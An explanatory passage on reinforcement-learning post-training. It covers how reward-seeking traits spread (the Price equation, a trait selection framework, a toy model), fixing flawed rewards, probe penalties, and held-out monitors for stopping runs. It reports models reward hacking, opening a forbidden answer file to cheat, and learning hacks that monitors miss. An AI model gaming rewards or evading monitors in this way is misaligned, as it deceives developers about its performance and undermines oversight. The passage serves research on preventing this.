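A trait can become more common without earning any reward itself. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, expresses this. If an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor $w$, which averages 1, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z).$$

Suppose 10% of rollouts contain reasoning about the grader, and an update makes those rollouts 1.2 times as probable on average. Their share rises to 12%, whether the reasoning caused the higher reward or only tended to accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, where reward depended only on the quality of each action. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes.

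This suggests that a developer who can recognise the trait could get a warning while it is still rare by checking whether rollouts that show it tend to earn above-average rewards. This check is similar to Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage for words that fool a verifier. The developer would need enough rollouts with the trait to estimate their average reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a broader framework called the Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

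*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, illustrates the idea with a toy model. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, but reasoning about the grader can help in every environment. If that habit carries over between environments, each success strengthens it in all of them. In simulations, the habit could take over even if it started out rarer, provided the training included enough environments. The toy model treats each rollout as either reward-seeking or not and assumes that the two kinds of skill develop separately, which the post calls unrealistic.

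If the prediction holds for real runs, a step budget that was safe for a narrow set of tasks may be too long for a broader one, even with the same model and algorithm. Broader tasks also make a better validation set, so a developer can't avoid the problem by using only narrow tasks. Neither the framework nor the toy model gives the number of steps after which reward-seeking becomes dangerous.

### Whether to repair the reward instead

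When the developer knows of a flaw in the reward and can fix it, fixing it is better than stopping early. Repairing a loophole in a test suite, for example, removes that exploit for the whole run, whereas a shorter run or a better problem order only limits how far the exploit spreads. Stopping early also gives up whatever the model would have learned later.

Some evidence suggests that better rewards can change behaviour broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness into ordinary reinforcement training. Results improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered topics such as reward hacking, deception and sycophancy.

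Another approach rewards how the model reaches its answer. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes work by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary rewards, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Cheating fell sharply when Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe, a small model that reads the larger one's internal activity. The models tested were about 1/300 the size of leading ones.

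Some leading models now rarely cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while several other companies' models had double-digit rates. These figures alone don't show whether the lower rates come from better rewards, monitoring or shorter training. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

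If the developer penalises every hack that a monitor detects during training, the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacking, including some hacks that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the task.

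A developer can also keep one monitor out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop. Choosing among 20 checkpoints optimizes against the monitor far less than thousands of updates that reward the model for evading it, so the monitor should stay informative for longer. As with a held-out reward model in RLHF, this fails if the monitor and the training reward miss the same exploits.

When the held-out monitor detects a new exploit, the developer can also pause the run, fix the reward and resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread. The choice of checkpoint probably matters, as it did in Huang, Wu and colleagues' ARMOR runs, although their problem was poor generalisation, not reward hacking.
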